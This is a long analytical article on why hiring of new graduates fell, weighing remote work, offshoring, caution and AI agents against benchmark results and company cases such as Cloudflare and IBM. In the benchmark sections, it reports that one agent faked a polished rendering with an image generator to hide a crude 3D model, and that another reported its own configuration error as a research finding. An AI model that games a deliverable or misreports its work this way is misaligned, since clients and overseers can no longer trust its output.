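A company that is unsure about demand can delay hiring with little harm if its existing staff can cope. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo argues that graduates' difficulties are simply part of a market in which companies neither hire nor fire much.

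The national figures for 2026 fit Slok's description. In September, employers hired the equivalent of 3.4% of their workforce and laid off 1% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). By early November, new claims for unemployment benefits were averaging 195,000 a week, the lowest on record. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but the unemployment rate still fell to 4% (Scripps News, 2026, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*).

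But caution should reduce hiring at every level, and senior hiring rose in Lambert and Schindler's data. Those data come mostly from LinkedIn profiles, which cover some workers better than others, but job advertisements also shifted towards experienced workers, with a smaller share open to people with three years' experience or less. Caution therefore explains why job searches were slow for nearly everyone, but not why companies that were hiring wanted more experience.

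### Offshoring and the number of graduates

Companies that learned to manage staff working from home could also manage cheaper staff in another country. If they moved junior work abroad and kept senior staff, entry-level hiring would fall in rich countries while senior hiring held up. Hiring followed that pattern in all four countries Lambert and Schindler studied, but we would expect the same pattern if AI were the cause.

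A better test would check whether the same companies hired more juniors abroad as they hired fewer at home. The ADP records can't show this because they cover only American jobs, and Lambert and Schindler's data leave out the countries where companies usually send such work. Offshoring is a plausible explanation, particularly for software and accounting, but nobody can reliably estimate its effect from these studies.

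When more graduates compete for the same number of jobs, more of them will be unemployed or underemployed, and employers can ask for more experience. This probably explains part of the trouble in computer science, where the number of degrees had more than doubled. But extra applicants don't give a company a reason to hire fewer beginners, and if anything, they should make beginners cheaper and easier to find. Entry-level hiring fell, so demand must have fallen too.

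### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work reduced this demand. Companies hire juniors partly for the experienced employees they will become. Working apart makes juniors harder to supervise and slows their learning, so they become a worse investment. In the researchers' model, a junior employee's value to the company is:

V(junior) = (s + p × V(senior)) / (r + p + q)

Here s is what the junior produces in a year, minus their pay and the cost of the senior staff time they use. The other letters are yearly rates. Juniors become seniors at rate p and leave at rate q, and the company discounts the future at interest rate r.

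Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senior employee is worth $100,000 to the company, s is $5,000, p is 0.3, q is 0.15 and r is 0.05. A junior is then worth $70,000. Now suppose remote work cuts p to 0.2, so that learning the job takes about five years instead of just over three, and extra supervision cuts s to $2,000. A junior's value falls to $55,000. If juniors and seniors are equally costly to recruit, the model implies that the junior share of hires falls from 41% to 35%, without any automation.

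To test the theory, Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from 2017 to 2025. They measured an occupation's exposure to remote work by how many of its advertisements in 2021 and 2022 offered at least some remote work. They measured its exposure to AI using the task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.

The two measures are hard to separate because they rank jobs similarly. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top of both, and electricians and janitors near the bottom. Across 683 occupations, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A study of AI alone could therefore be picking up the effect of remote work, and vice versa.

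Lambert and Schindler estimated the effect of each measure alone, then both together. The table shows how many percentage points further the junior share of new hires fell when exposure was one standard deviation higher.

| Comparison | Exposure to | Alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between occupations | Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Between occupations | AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Between firms | Remote work | −1.88 | −1.57 |
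| Between firms | AI | −1.59 | −0.45 |

AI and remote work each look important alone, but when the calculation includes both, AI's apparent effect shrinks by about 70% and remote work's by less than a fifth.

By 2025, remote work had shifted hiring towards experienced workers enough to matter to applicants. Financial analysts, for example, are far more exposed to remote work than construction carpenters. Relative to carpenters, about one in 20 new hires for analyst jobs had shifted from a junior to a more senior person, and employers had started asking for more than three years' experience in one in 33 advertisements.

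The junior share of hires fell by 8 to 11 percentage points in the four countries. Comparing analysts with carpenters doesn't show how much of that decline remote work caused, because it can't show what would have happened to both groups without remote work.

The result also depends somewhat on the measures. Lambert and Schindler tried 24 combinations of outcomes and alternative measures, and remote work had the larger effect in 22. AI had the larger effect in the other two, both of which used an index of whether people could do a job from home, not whether employers offered remote work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that their payroll result held when they left out occupations suited to remote work, so the two teams disagree about how much remote work matters.

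Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, isn't convinced by Lambert and Schindler. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *What if remote work—or the millennial boss*, that they have "only very indirect measures of remote work" and even weaker measures of AI use. The same jobs involve both remote work and AI, he said, and a correlation doesn't establish that either caused the decline.

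His objection is only partly fair when applied to remote work. Lambert and Schindler also compared firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 with firms whose mix of occupations was similarly exposed to remote work and AI. The first group later shifted away from beginners by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more than the comparison firms. An advertisement is an imperfect guide to where people work, but it reflects the employer's own decision.

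Cappelli has a stronger case on AI. The study has no record of which firms used it, and Lambert and Schindler say they couldn't find one on the necessary scale. If the task ratings are a poor guide to actual use, AI's effect could look smaller than it was. Lambert and Schindler simulated random errors in the ratings and found that these would have to be implausibly large to produce their result, but the actual errors may not be random. The two don't rule out strong effects from AI, and their data stop in 2025.

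Cappelli accepts that remote work harms beginners. He told Lichtenberg about his research at a multinational financial company, based on 38 group interviews with roughly 760 employees. Managers and new hires said that junior staff "were lost much longer". One manager had to create a special training program after finding that people hired since the move to remote work knew noticeably less after three months than earlier recruits had.

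American unemployment figures also point to remote work. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026), a New York Fed article, compares jobs that people can do from home with jobs they can't. Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025, while it fell slightly among older graduates. In jobs suited to remote work, young graduates' unemployment rose by almost a percentage point. In other jobs, the gap between young and older graduates widened in 2020 but soon returned to normal.

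From these figures, the three economists estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it covers a rise of only about 0.6 percentage points, averaged over several years. The rate for recent graduates rose by two points between March 2019 and March 2026, so the 64% doesn't necessarily apply to the job market that the class of 2026 entered.

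Their best evidence comes from one large company. It hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed and went back to hiring them when the offices reopened, except on teams spread across different places, where it kept choosing experienced people. Interest rates and the economy were the same for both kinds of team, so they can't explain the difference. Readers commenting on the article objected that the company's software engineers may not be typical, and that orders to return to the office can make experienced staff quit, which creates openings for younger people.

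### When the decline began

Junior hiring started falling before most companies were using AI. In the four countries Lambert and Schindler studied, the junior share of hires dipped during the pandemic and then fell sharply from late 2022, when ChatGPT had just come out. Their comparison of occupations found that, in the jobs most exposed to remote work, the share of advertisements open to beginners began falling around 2020. Even in late 2026, only 25% of American workplaces used AI, according to the Census Bureau survey that Lichtenberg cites in his article on Goldman's figures.

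These dates make it very unlikely that AI tools in everyday use started the decline, but they may have prolonged it. The essay *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests looking for AI's effects from May 2025, when Anthropic released its programming agent Claude Code, rather than from ChatGPT's launch. Most studies of AI and hiring have little data from after May 2025.

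The timing doesn't fit remote work perfectly either, since it spread in 2020 and employers were still hiring at a record pace in early 2022. Lambert and Schindler suggest that companies changed their hiring only once emergency remote work had become permanent. The hiring boom may also have hidden the problem, because companies desperate for staff will hire people they would rather not train.

### What companies say about AI

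Axios reported that Meta, Pinterest and Block all cited AI's ability to automate some tasks when they announced layoffs. But Cappelli, who hears a different explanation from employers, told Lichtenberg that "AI is mainly an excuse for layoffs and not hiring." He said companies want to get more work out of fewer people anyway.

Executives have good reasons to exaggerate AI's part in job cuts. Blaming weak sales or their own over-hiring invites awkward questions from shareholders, while crediting AI makes the cuts sound like progress. When a company that sells AI, such as Meta, says its products can replace staff, it is also advertising them.

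Other companies have reasons to play down AI's role. Most Americans already think AI is advancing too fast, so a consumer brand risks a backlash. Employees are also unlikely to help automate their work if they expect to lose their jobs afterward. A company that doesn't replace people who leave can avoid giving the public a reason.

Companies can also cut jobs because of AI without using it to do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm compiles the layoff count, said in April that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, it is replacing "the money for those roles". For example, a company that dismissed 1,000 people to pay for chips and data centers could truthfully give AI as the reason, even if no software could do their work.

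Challenger's firm records the reasons employers give. The monthly totals below come from Blumenfeld, the AI figures for May and October come from Lichtenberg, and the latest AI figures come from a Chinese news report, 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Announced job cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
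| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The count depends on a few large announcements and on how companies choose to explain them. It fell by 97% between May and October and then grew sixteenfold in a month, and AI's real effect on work can't have changed that much so quickly. Some of the cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, announced in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

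Employers attributed a third of November's cuts to market and economic conditions, more than to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Challenger noted that consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI. Insurers don't sell AI, which weakens the idea that companies blame it for layoffs only to promote their products. But insurers may still want to impress their shareholders.

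The AI-attributed cuts average about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of the 1.6 million layoffs that American employers made in September. More important for graduates, the count covers only announced layoffs. AI would hurt people who have never had a job mainly through hiring freezes, unadvertised jobs and departing staff who aren't replaced. Lichtenberg points out that Goldman's similar tally of 208,000 AI-related cuts since May 2023 leaves these out too.

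Goldman tried to capture more of this with a model, and in June it estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. That is tiny compared with the 5.4 million people hired in September, but it could still matter if most of the missing jobs were for beginners in a few fields. In August the bank described AI's drag on hiring as clearly visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026).

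Employers' answers about hiring are more useful here than layoff announcements. Human Resources Director's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* reports that three in ten human-resources leaders in the United States and Canada said they were shifting from entry-level to mid-level recruits, and 56% said AI had reduced senior staff's need to give juniors basic research, writing, analysis and administrative work. Since nearly twice as many reported a change in tasks as a change in hiring, many companies seem to be giving juniors other work instead of doing without them.

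### How the causes combine

Cappelli thinks companies paused entry-level hiring in 2022 and 2023 to see what AI could do before committing themselves, which fits the early drop that Tucker and the résumé researchers found. Such a pause makes it harder to say whether AI caused the shortage, because companies were reacting to AI even though it had not taken anyone's job. Cappelli says some companies have since stopped waiting and are giving new hires more challenging work.

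A hiring freeze that begins for financial reasons can last because of AI. Suppose a company normally employs ten junior analysts and stops replacing them in 2023 because money is tight. By 2026 all ten have left or been promoted. The company can afford to hire again, but its senior staff now use AI for first drafts, so it hires only six.

Without the freeze, the employer would still have had juniors in those four jobs and might have kept them, since layoffs are costly and unpleasant. Without AI, it would have hired ten. An economist could therefore attribute all four lost jobs to either the freeze or AI, depending on which one they imagine removing. This is why we can't add up estimates such as 64% for remote work and up to a quarter for interest rates, then assign the remainder to AI.

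Remote work may have similarly made junior employees' tasks easier to give to a chatbot, because a manager who can't sit beside a junior has to write out each task in full and wait for the finished result.

Goldman's economists expect most of the job losses from AI to come in the next recession. Routine work, such as clerical jobs and operating machines, lost some of its share of American employment in the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never regained it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, attributes this to companies delaying automation layoffs until downturns. If they do so again, the low layoff rate of 2026 is only limited reassurance to graduates who found a job.

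## Can AI agents do the work new graduates were hired for?

Vaishali Hireraddi, the University of California, Davis, student who had applied to 500 jobs, told Semafor in May 2026 that "every other day, a new AI agent is being released in the market". She was describing the job market, not the reason for the booing. To impress recruiters, she was paying $100 a month for Claude to build sample projects, including one that predicts whether an online shopper is about to buy or just browsing. A company might once have given that project to someone in a junior analyst job, the kind her degree prepares people for.

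Her estimate is too high for major releases. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, added at least 20 models between March 2025 and May 2026, or about one every three weeks. METR doesn't test every model, and GPT-5.5 was missing from the page. Releases also come in bursts. Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that Anthropic and Meta launched new models on November 9, 2026, and Google made one broadly available the next day.

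Companies can also build many different agents on a single model. If Hireraddi was counting all of those, her figure may have been right or even too low. But many new agents do much the same things as old ones, so the number of releases is weak evidence about jobs.

Agents can now do much of the work companies used to give first-year office staff, mainly tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. They are much less reliable at delivering finished professional work without help. Whether a company hires fewer graduates depends on who checks the agents' work, how much more work the company wants done, and whether it thinks it will need experienced staff later.

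### One first-year job, task by task

A job is a bundle of tasks, and an agent may be good at some and bad at others. Epoch AI, a research group, tested agents on its own staff's regular work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that agents did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgment. Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates making them. When the same model was asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it included too much information.

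The table applies this pattern to a junior analyst at a consulting firm. The hours are invented.

| Task | Hours a week without an agent | What the agent does | Hours a person still spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and clean data | 12 | Most of it | 3, checking |
| Make standard charts | 6 | Nearly all of it | 1, checking |
| Write the report | 10 | A first draft | 5, checking and rewriting |
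| Work out what the results mean for the client | 4 | Offers suggestions | 4 |
| Talk to clients and colleagues | 8 | Very little | 8 |
| Total | 40 | | 21 |

No analyst's whole job has disappeared, but a firm with ten analysts now needs 210 hours of their time a week instead of 400, or about five people. It can get there without layoffs by not replacing the next five who leave. But if cheaper reports bring in twice as many orders, the firm needs 420 hours with the same agent and has work for all ten.

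Nine of the remaining 21 hours are for checking and rewriting, and a beginner may not be good at that. In one of Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An experienced researcher would probably recognise the mistake, but a new graduate might pass it on to the boss. If the firm gives the checking to senior staff, each junior has 12 hours of work left, and three people could do what ten did before.

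Checking also determines whether using the agent saves any time. If a task takes a person t hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking takes k hours, the expected human time with the agent is:

k + (1 − p) × t

The second term is the expected time spent redoing the work when the agent fails. The agent saves time only if k is less than p × t. For a four-hour task that the agent gets right 80% of the time, with half an hour of checking, the expected time falls from 4 hours to 1.3. If the agent succeeds only half the time and checking takes two hours, it saves no time. The formula assumes that the checker catches every error and that failed attempts are worthless, neither of which is quite true.

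### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR's time horizon is the most widely quoted measure of progress in AI agents. METR first pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent try the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here, t is the time the task takes a person, b is how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks the agent can manage, not how long it can run. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people.

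In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had to add harder tasks to measure this because, as it had warned in May, its existing ones gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

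An agent with a horizon of 27 hours fails half the time on tasks of that length, so a manager can't hand over three days' work without checking the result. If b were 1, the agent would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about seven hours. But the failures are concentrated in certain tasks. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who learns which tasks an agent reliably completes can safely delegate those, even if its average success rate is poor.

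METR compares its tasks to work given to a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, but the people it timed had about five years' relevant experience on average. A new graduate would probably take longer, so METR's horizon may understate how well agents do against beginners on this kind of work.

Other limits matter more for office jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score most of them. Most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR also tried some tasks that need judgment. Its staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI models useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

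The exact horizon is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how the horizons would change if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, by as much as people typically differ from one another. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 27 hours into about 12 or 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the evidence for rapid improvement is much stronger than the evidence for any single horizon.

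Work inside AI companies suggests a bigger gap between tests and practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from models' benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google used AI for their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparisons rely on converting one score into another, so the exact multiples are doubtful, but only a huge error in the conversion would remove the gap.

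### Tests on paid work

The Remote Labor Index is closer to the work many of the graduates who booed had trained for. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as video, animation, graphic design, audio, architecture and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

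The best agent completed 2.5% of the index's projects when the index came out, and the top score later rose to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November 2026, about twice GPT-6 Astra's 20.8%. The best agent therefore still fails on more than half of the projects about a year after the index came out.

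One project was to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover. The newer models' animations were smoother and matched the sound better, but the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not accept even Fable 5's version as finished work. That is some comfort to an animator like Alexander Rose Tyson, the graduate who described the mood at the University of Central Florida, but the judgment predates Fable 5.2, whose automation rate was more than double Fable 5's.

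Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had used an image generator instead of rendering the picture from its 3D model, which was crude and malformed. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have missed the problem. The researchers also built an AI judge, which overestimated the automation rates of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of two to three. They attribute this to the judge's trouble with professional software, a weakness it shares with the agents it was judging. Companies therefore can't yet rely on a second agent to check the first one's work.

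On these projects, agents didn't do worse when the work took people longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. In creative work, the length of a task is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. The common assumption that AI will take beginners' jobs first, because beginners do short, simple tasks, may be right in software.

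The tests on Epoch's own work had a stricter standard. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria that Hong and colleagues would apply to an employee, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up, tested six models, including those two, and again none met the standard. The criteria the models met may have been the easy ones, so the 65% doesn't mean that AI can take over 65% of a job.

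Results from simulated offices are better, at least for the leading model. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 successfully completed 69.6% of nine-hour workdays in which duties changed and the agent had to follow the organisation's rules. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. An employer's results could therefore depend heavily on which agent it buys.

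In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests and concluded that even high scores would not imply automation of whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained. A freelance project comes with a written brief and all the necessary files. In an office, a junior employee often has to find out what the boss wants, notice that a file is missing, ask the right colleague for it, and remember the answer next time.

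But these tests don't show that graduates' jobs are safe either. METR, the Remote Labor Index and Epoch all compared agents with working professionals, and none of them had new graduates do the same tasks. Many graduates would also fail to meet Epoch's standard in their first week. Companies have always accepted that, because a graduate who writes poor reports in June may write good ones by Christmas and manage a team a few years later. The case for hiring beginners therefore now depends more on what they will be able to do later.

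### What Cloudflare and IBM did

In May 2026, the internet company Cloudflare cut about 1,100 jobs, a fifth of its staff, while reporting record revenue growth. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, credited AI and told investors that some employees had become two, ten or a hundred times more productive since the previous November, according to TechCentral.ie. The company's use of AI had risen by more than 600% in three months.

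Most of the people Cloudflare dismissed were what Prince called "measurers", a group in which he included middle managers and staff in finance, legal work and internal auditing. He said the cuts affected very few engineers or salespeople, The Stack reported. New graduates weren't the main target, but finance and auditing departments do hire beginners, so the cuts may still have removed some entry-level jobs. Computer science graduates had less to fear from the cuts than the headlines suggested.

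AI's abilities alone don't explain who lost their jobs; demand for the work also mattered. Angelo (2026), in *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce*, cites Anthropic research that found AI could in theory do most of the tasks in engineering, sales, finance, law and management. Cloudflare still kept its engineers because it wanted more products and more customers, but it had no use for twice as many audits.

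Some executives doubt explanations like Prince's. The investor Marc Andreessen said large companies are generally overstaffed and can now use AI as a "silver bullet excuse" for cuts they should have made anyway. Prince said Cloudflare had a record number of open positions, which doesn't fit a company in trouble but would fit one that had hired the wrong people during the pandemic.

Cloudflare was also recruiting beginners. Despite its title, Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Wiping Out Entry-level Jobs* (2026) lists Cloudflare with Dropbox and LinkedIn among companies planning much larger programs for interns and new graduates. A personal blog, survival8 (2026), reports that Cloudflare had 1,111 paid internships and almost a million applications. If those figures are right, there were about 900 applications for each place. Internships end after a few months, so they make up for lost jobs only if the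 company then hires the interns.

Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026) reports that IBM's human-resources chief, Nickle LaMoreaux, announced the plan in February. She conceded much of what graduates fear, saying of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier that "AI can do most of them". IBM responded by rewriting the jobs. A junior developer used to spend 34 hours a week coding, and now works with clients, helps with marketing or builds new products. In human resources, junior staff step in when a chatbot can't help, according to Business Report's *IBM bets on young talent as AI reshapes the workforce*.

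This is good evidence that a company can automate most of a junior job and still want juniors, but weaker evidence that many more graduates will find work. Constantz reports in *IBM to triple entry-level US hiring with roles recast for AI era* that IBM counts career changers and people returning to work as entry-level, and that it refused to give hiring figures. The tripled number could still be small, and outsiders can't check whether IBM keeps its promise. IBM also cut about 1% of its 270,000 staff in 2025.

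Other employers are also changing what beginners do. Semafor reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities is making its first-year analyst program less specialised, and that the accounting firm KPMG is testing a program that trains 1,000 audit interns in problem solving and communication. Neither change shows whether the employer will hire more or fewer people.

Some executives report cutting entry-level roles because of AI, but most of those in another survey don't expect it to reduce their total staff. The British Standards Institution surveyed 850 business leaders in seven countries, and 39% said they had already reduced or cut entry-level roles because of AI. The consulting firm EY surveyed 240 chief executives in financial services, and 60% expected their investment in AI to maintain or increase their total staff, while 28% expected it to reduce it. Both findings can be right, because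 a company can cut junior roles without reducing its total staff.

### Who will train the next experienced workers?

LaMoreaux argues for hiring beginners mainly because they will be the experienced staff in five years. A company that stops hiring them will have to recruit mid-level people from competitors, which she said costs 30% more, and those recruits will need time to learn how the company works. She predicted that the most successful companies in three to five years would be the ones that "doubled down on entry-level hiring", according to Fortune (2026). PwC, which had partly cut back its own graduate hiring, now warns clients that they risk leaving their organisations without a future.

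The argument is sound for the economy as a whole, but a single company can still save money by letting others do the training, because trained people can leave. Each experienced employee a company gets by training costs C / s, where C is the net cost of training one beginner and s is the share who stay. Recruiting one from a competitor costs m × T, where m is the extra pay per year and T is the number of years the recruit stays.

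If training costs $60,000 per person and half of the trainees stay, each experienced employee costs the company $120,000. Poaching one at a 30% premium on a $100,000 salary costs an extra $90,000 over three years, so poaching saves money. But if the recruit also needs $40,000 worth of time to settle in, the total is $130,000 and training is slightly cheaper. Large employers that keep most of their trainees have more reason to train than small firms that regularly lose people to bigger rivals.

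AI can change this calculation in either direction. Junior analysts used to cover part of the cost of their training by cleaning data and making charts, so if an agent does that work, C goes up. In principle, beginners could make up the difference by accepting lower pay, but the payroll records showed no obvious sign of lower starting salaries in exposed jobs. But Axios mentions an early study, from 2023, which found that AI helped new employees learn quickly and reduced turnover, which would lower C and raise s.

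If every company poaches experienced people instead of training graduates, those people become scarce and the premium for hiring them rises until training is worth the money again. But a company that starts training at that point has to wait years for the results, and the graduates it turned down earlier have missed years of work experience.

The training argument also assumes that companies will still need experienced people. An employer that expects agents to do mid-level work by 2031 has no reason to spend five years preparing someone for it. That expectation isn't absurd given how quickly agents have improved on freelance projects, but it is risky. Training juniors unnecessarily wastes some money, but wrongly stopping could leave a company without anyone who can tell when the agents are wrong.

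### The forecasts so far

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could wipe out about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, or by 2030. Nobody publishes a count of such jobs. The nearest measure is employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, which in the payroll study fell by about 11% from all causes between November 2022 and June 2026. That is roughly 3% a year. Halving the number of jobs in five years would take a fall of about 13% a year.

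On that measure, Amodei's forecast is off course but hasn't failed. He said only that it "could" happen, more than three years remain, and agents are improving much faster than employment is falling.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, made a prediction that is easier to check when he told a Semafor conference in April 2026 that unemployment among recent graduates would reach 30% within two years. The New York Fed's rate was 5.7% at the time and had fallen to 5.2% by the third quarter. For Warner to be right, the rate would have to rise about 25 percentage points by the spring of 2028, to more than twice its pandemic peak.

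Warner could easily be wrong even if Amodei is right. In the third quarter of 2026, about 55 of every 100 graduates in the labour force had jobs that needed a degree. If half of those jobs disappeared and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment among graduates would rise to about 32%, close to Warner's figure. But if one displaced graduate became unemployed for every eight who took jobs that need no degree, which is about the current ratio among graduates, unemployment would rise only to about 8%. About 70% of employed graduates would then be underemployed, compared with 42.5% now.

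This calculation is deliberately extreme. Many of those 55 jobs, such as nursing, aren't the kind Amodei meant, and if so many people looked for shop and restaurant work at once, some might not find it. But it shows that the unemployment rate is a poor warning sign. If agents do replace graduates on a large scale, the first clear sign will more likely be a rise in underemployment. Underemployment was about the same in the third quarter of 2026 as at the end of 2025.

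## Will the gains from AI go to only a few people in technology?

Some young people resented AI because of who was getting rich from it. Kareen Gill, the politics graduate who had noticed fewer internships, told NPR that AI was "making billionaires richer". Austin Burkett, the game designer, said of the executives who praise AI, "These are not the people who have to worry about rent". He told The Verge that calling AI just a tool hides companies' desire for profit. Penny Oliver found the videos of booing cathartic because it felt as if there were "never any consequences for rich people".

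All three were commenting on other colleges' ceremonies. The closest evidence from a booed ceremony comes from Alexander Rose Tyson, who recalled that Gloria Caulfield had put off some of her audience by praising rich executives. The evidence therefore better supports resentment of the rich as a reason other young people enjoyed the booing than as a cause of it.

The fear combines three claims: that AI's owners will gain the most, that workers will lose income, and that graduates will fall behind other people. Owners could gain the most without workers losing income if everyone gains something. Graduates could also fall behind electricians, for example, while workers as a whole do well.

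In the year to autumn 2026, American companies' profits grew almost four times as fast as the economy, while average hourly pay rose only slightly faster than inflation. Nobody has established how much AI contributed to this. Wealthy shareholders who have never worked in technology also gained.

### Who the public expects to gain

In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 47% of Americans said the people and organisations leading AI development do not represent their interests, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 5% said these leaders do represent their interests, a figure that is low partly because 46% said they didn't know enough to answer.

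People who said they knew a great deal about AI were no more trusting. Quinnipiac University found that 64% of them felt unrepresented and 9% felt represented. But the question asked about their interests in general, so some may have been thinking of military uses or the environment.

Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 51% of workers surveyed by Ipsos expected widespread use of AI at work to benefit only or mostly business owners and executives, while 6% expected workers to gain most. Groundwork is an advocacy group that campaigns against inequality, so it had an interest in the result, but the sample was sound. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) reports that Ipsos interviewed 1,533 people in June, with a margin of error of 2.7 points.

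Young adults are more hopeful than their elders that the gains will spread. In a poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 64% of all respondents thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone. Among people under 30, 45% thought such gains were somewhat or very likely, even though that age group was more anxious about losing jobs. Gill and Burkett's view is therefore common among people their age, but far from universal.

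Some of the suspicion has little to do with AI. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,265 people in December 2025 and found that a large majority thought the country was rigged for the elite. People who already believe that will probably expect any new technology to favor the elite too.

### Where the money saved goes

When a company replaces some of its staff's work with AI, the saving can go to its owners, its customers, its remaining staff or the company that sells the AI. For example, suppose a hypothetical firm sells $1 million worth of reports a year and pays $600,000 in wages. If AI lets it cut the wage bill by $100,000 and costs $20,000, the net saving is $80,000.

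| Who gets the $80,000 | Wages | AI supplier | Other costs | Profit | Customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $600,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The owners | $500,000 | $20,000 | $300,000 | $180,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Customers | $500,000 | $20,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $920,000 |
| Remaining staff | $580,000 | $20,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The AI supplier | $500,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

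The owners keep the money if the firm has few competitors and can easily replace its staff. If rivals buy the same AI and compete on price, customers get most of it. Staff can claim it if they are hard to replace or have a strong union. The AI supplier can take it by raising its price to $100,000, but only if the firm has no other good AI to buy.

Wages fall as a share of sales in every case, even when the remaining staff get the whole saving. A raise for those staff also doesn't help a graduate the firm would otherwise have hired, but lower prices help the graduate a little as a customer.

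Students' fear that a few people in technology will take everything is closest to the last row. That outcome depends on AI companies facing little competition for years.

### What owners have gained

Corporate profits reached $4.42 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, or 13.37% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. Profits had grown 23% in a year, while GDP had grown 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). The increase in profits equaled more than two-fifths of the increase in GDP, though this comparison is rough because American companies earn some of their profits abroad.

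This is good evidence that owners did well, but it doesn't show that AI was the reason. Profits also surged in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Profit growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 was the fastest since the end of 2021 (Batten, 2026, *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged*).

Much of the wealth from AI comes from rising share prices. Rogelberg calls the result "K-shaped", where the upper arm is the gains of the "Magnificent 7", a group of large technology companies that includes Nvidia and Google's parent Alphabet. People who own a lot of those shares have become richer, while people who live on their wages have not.

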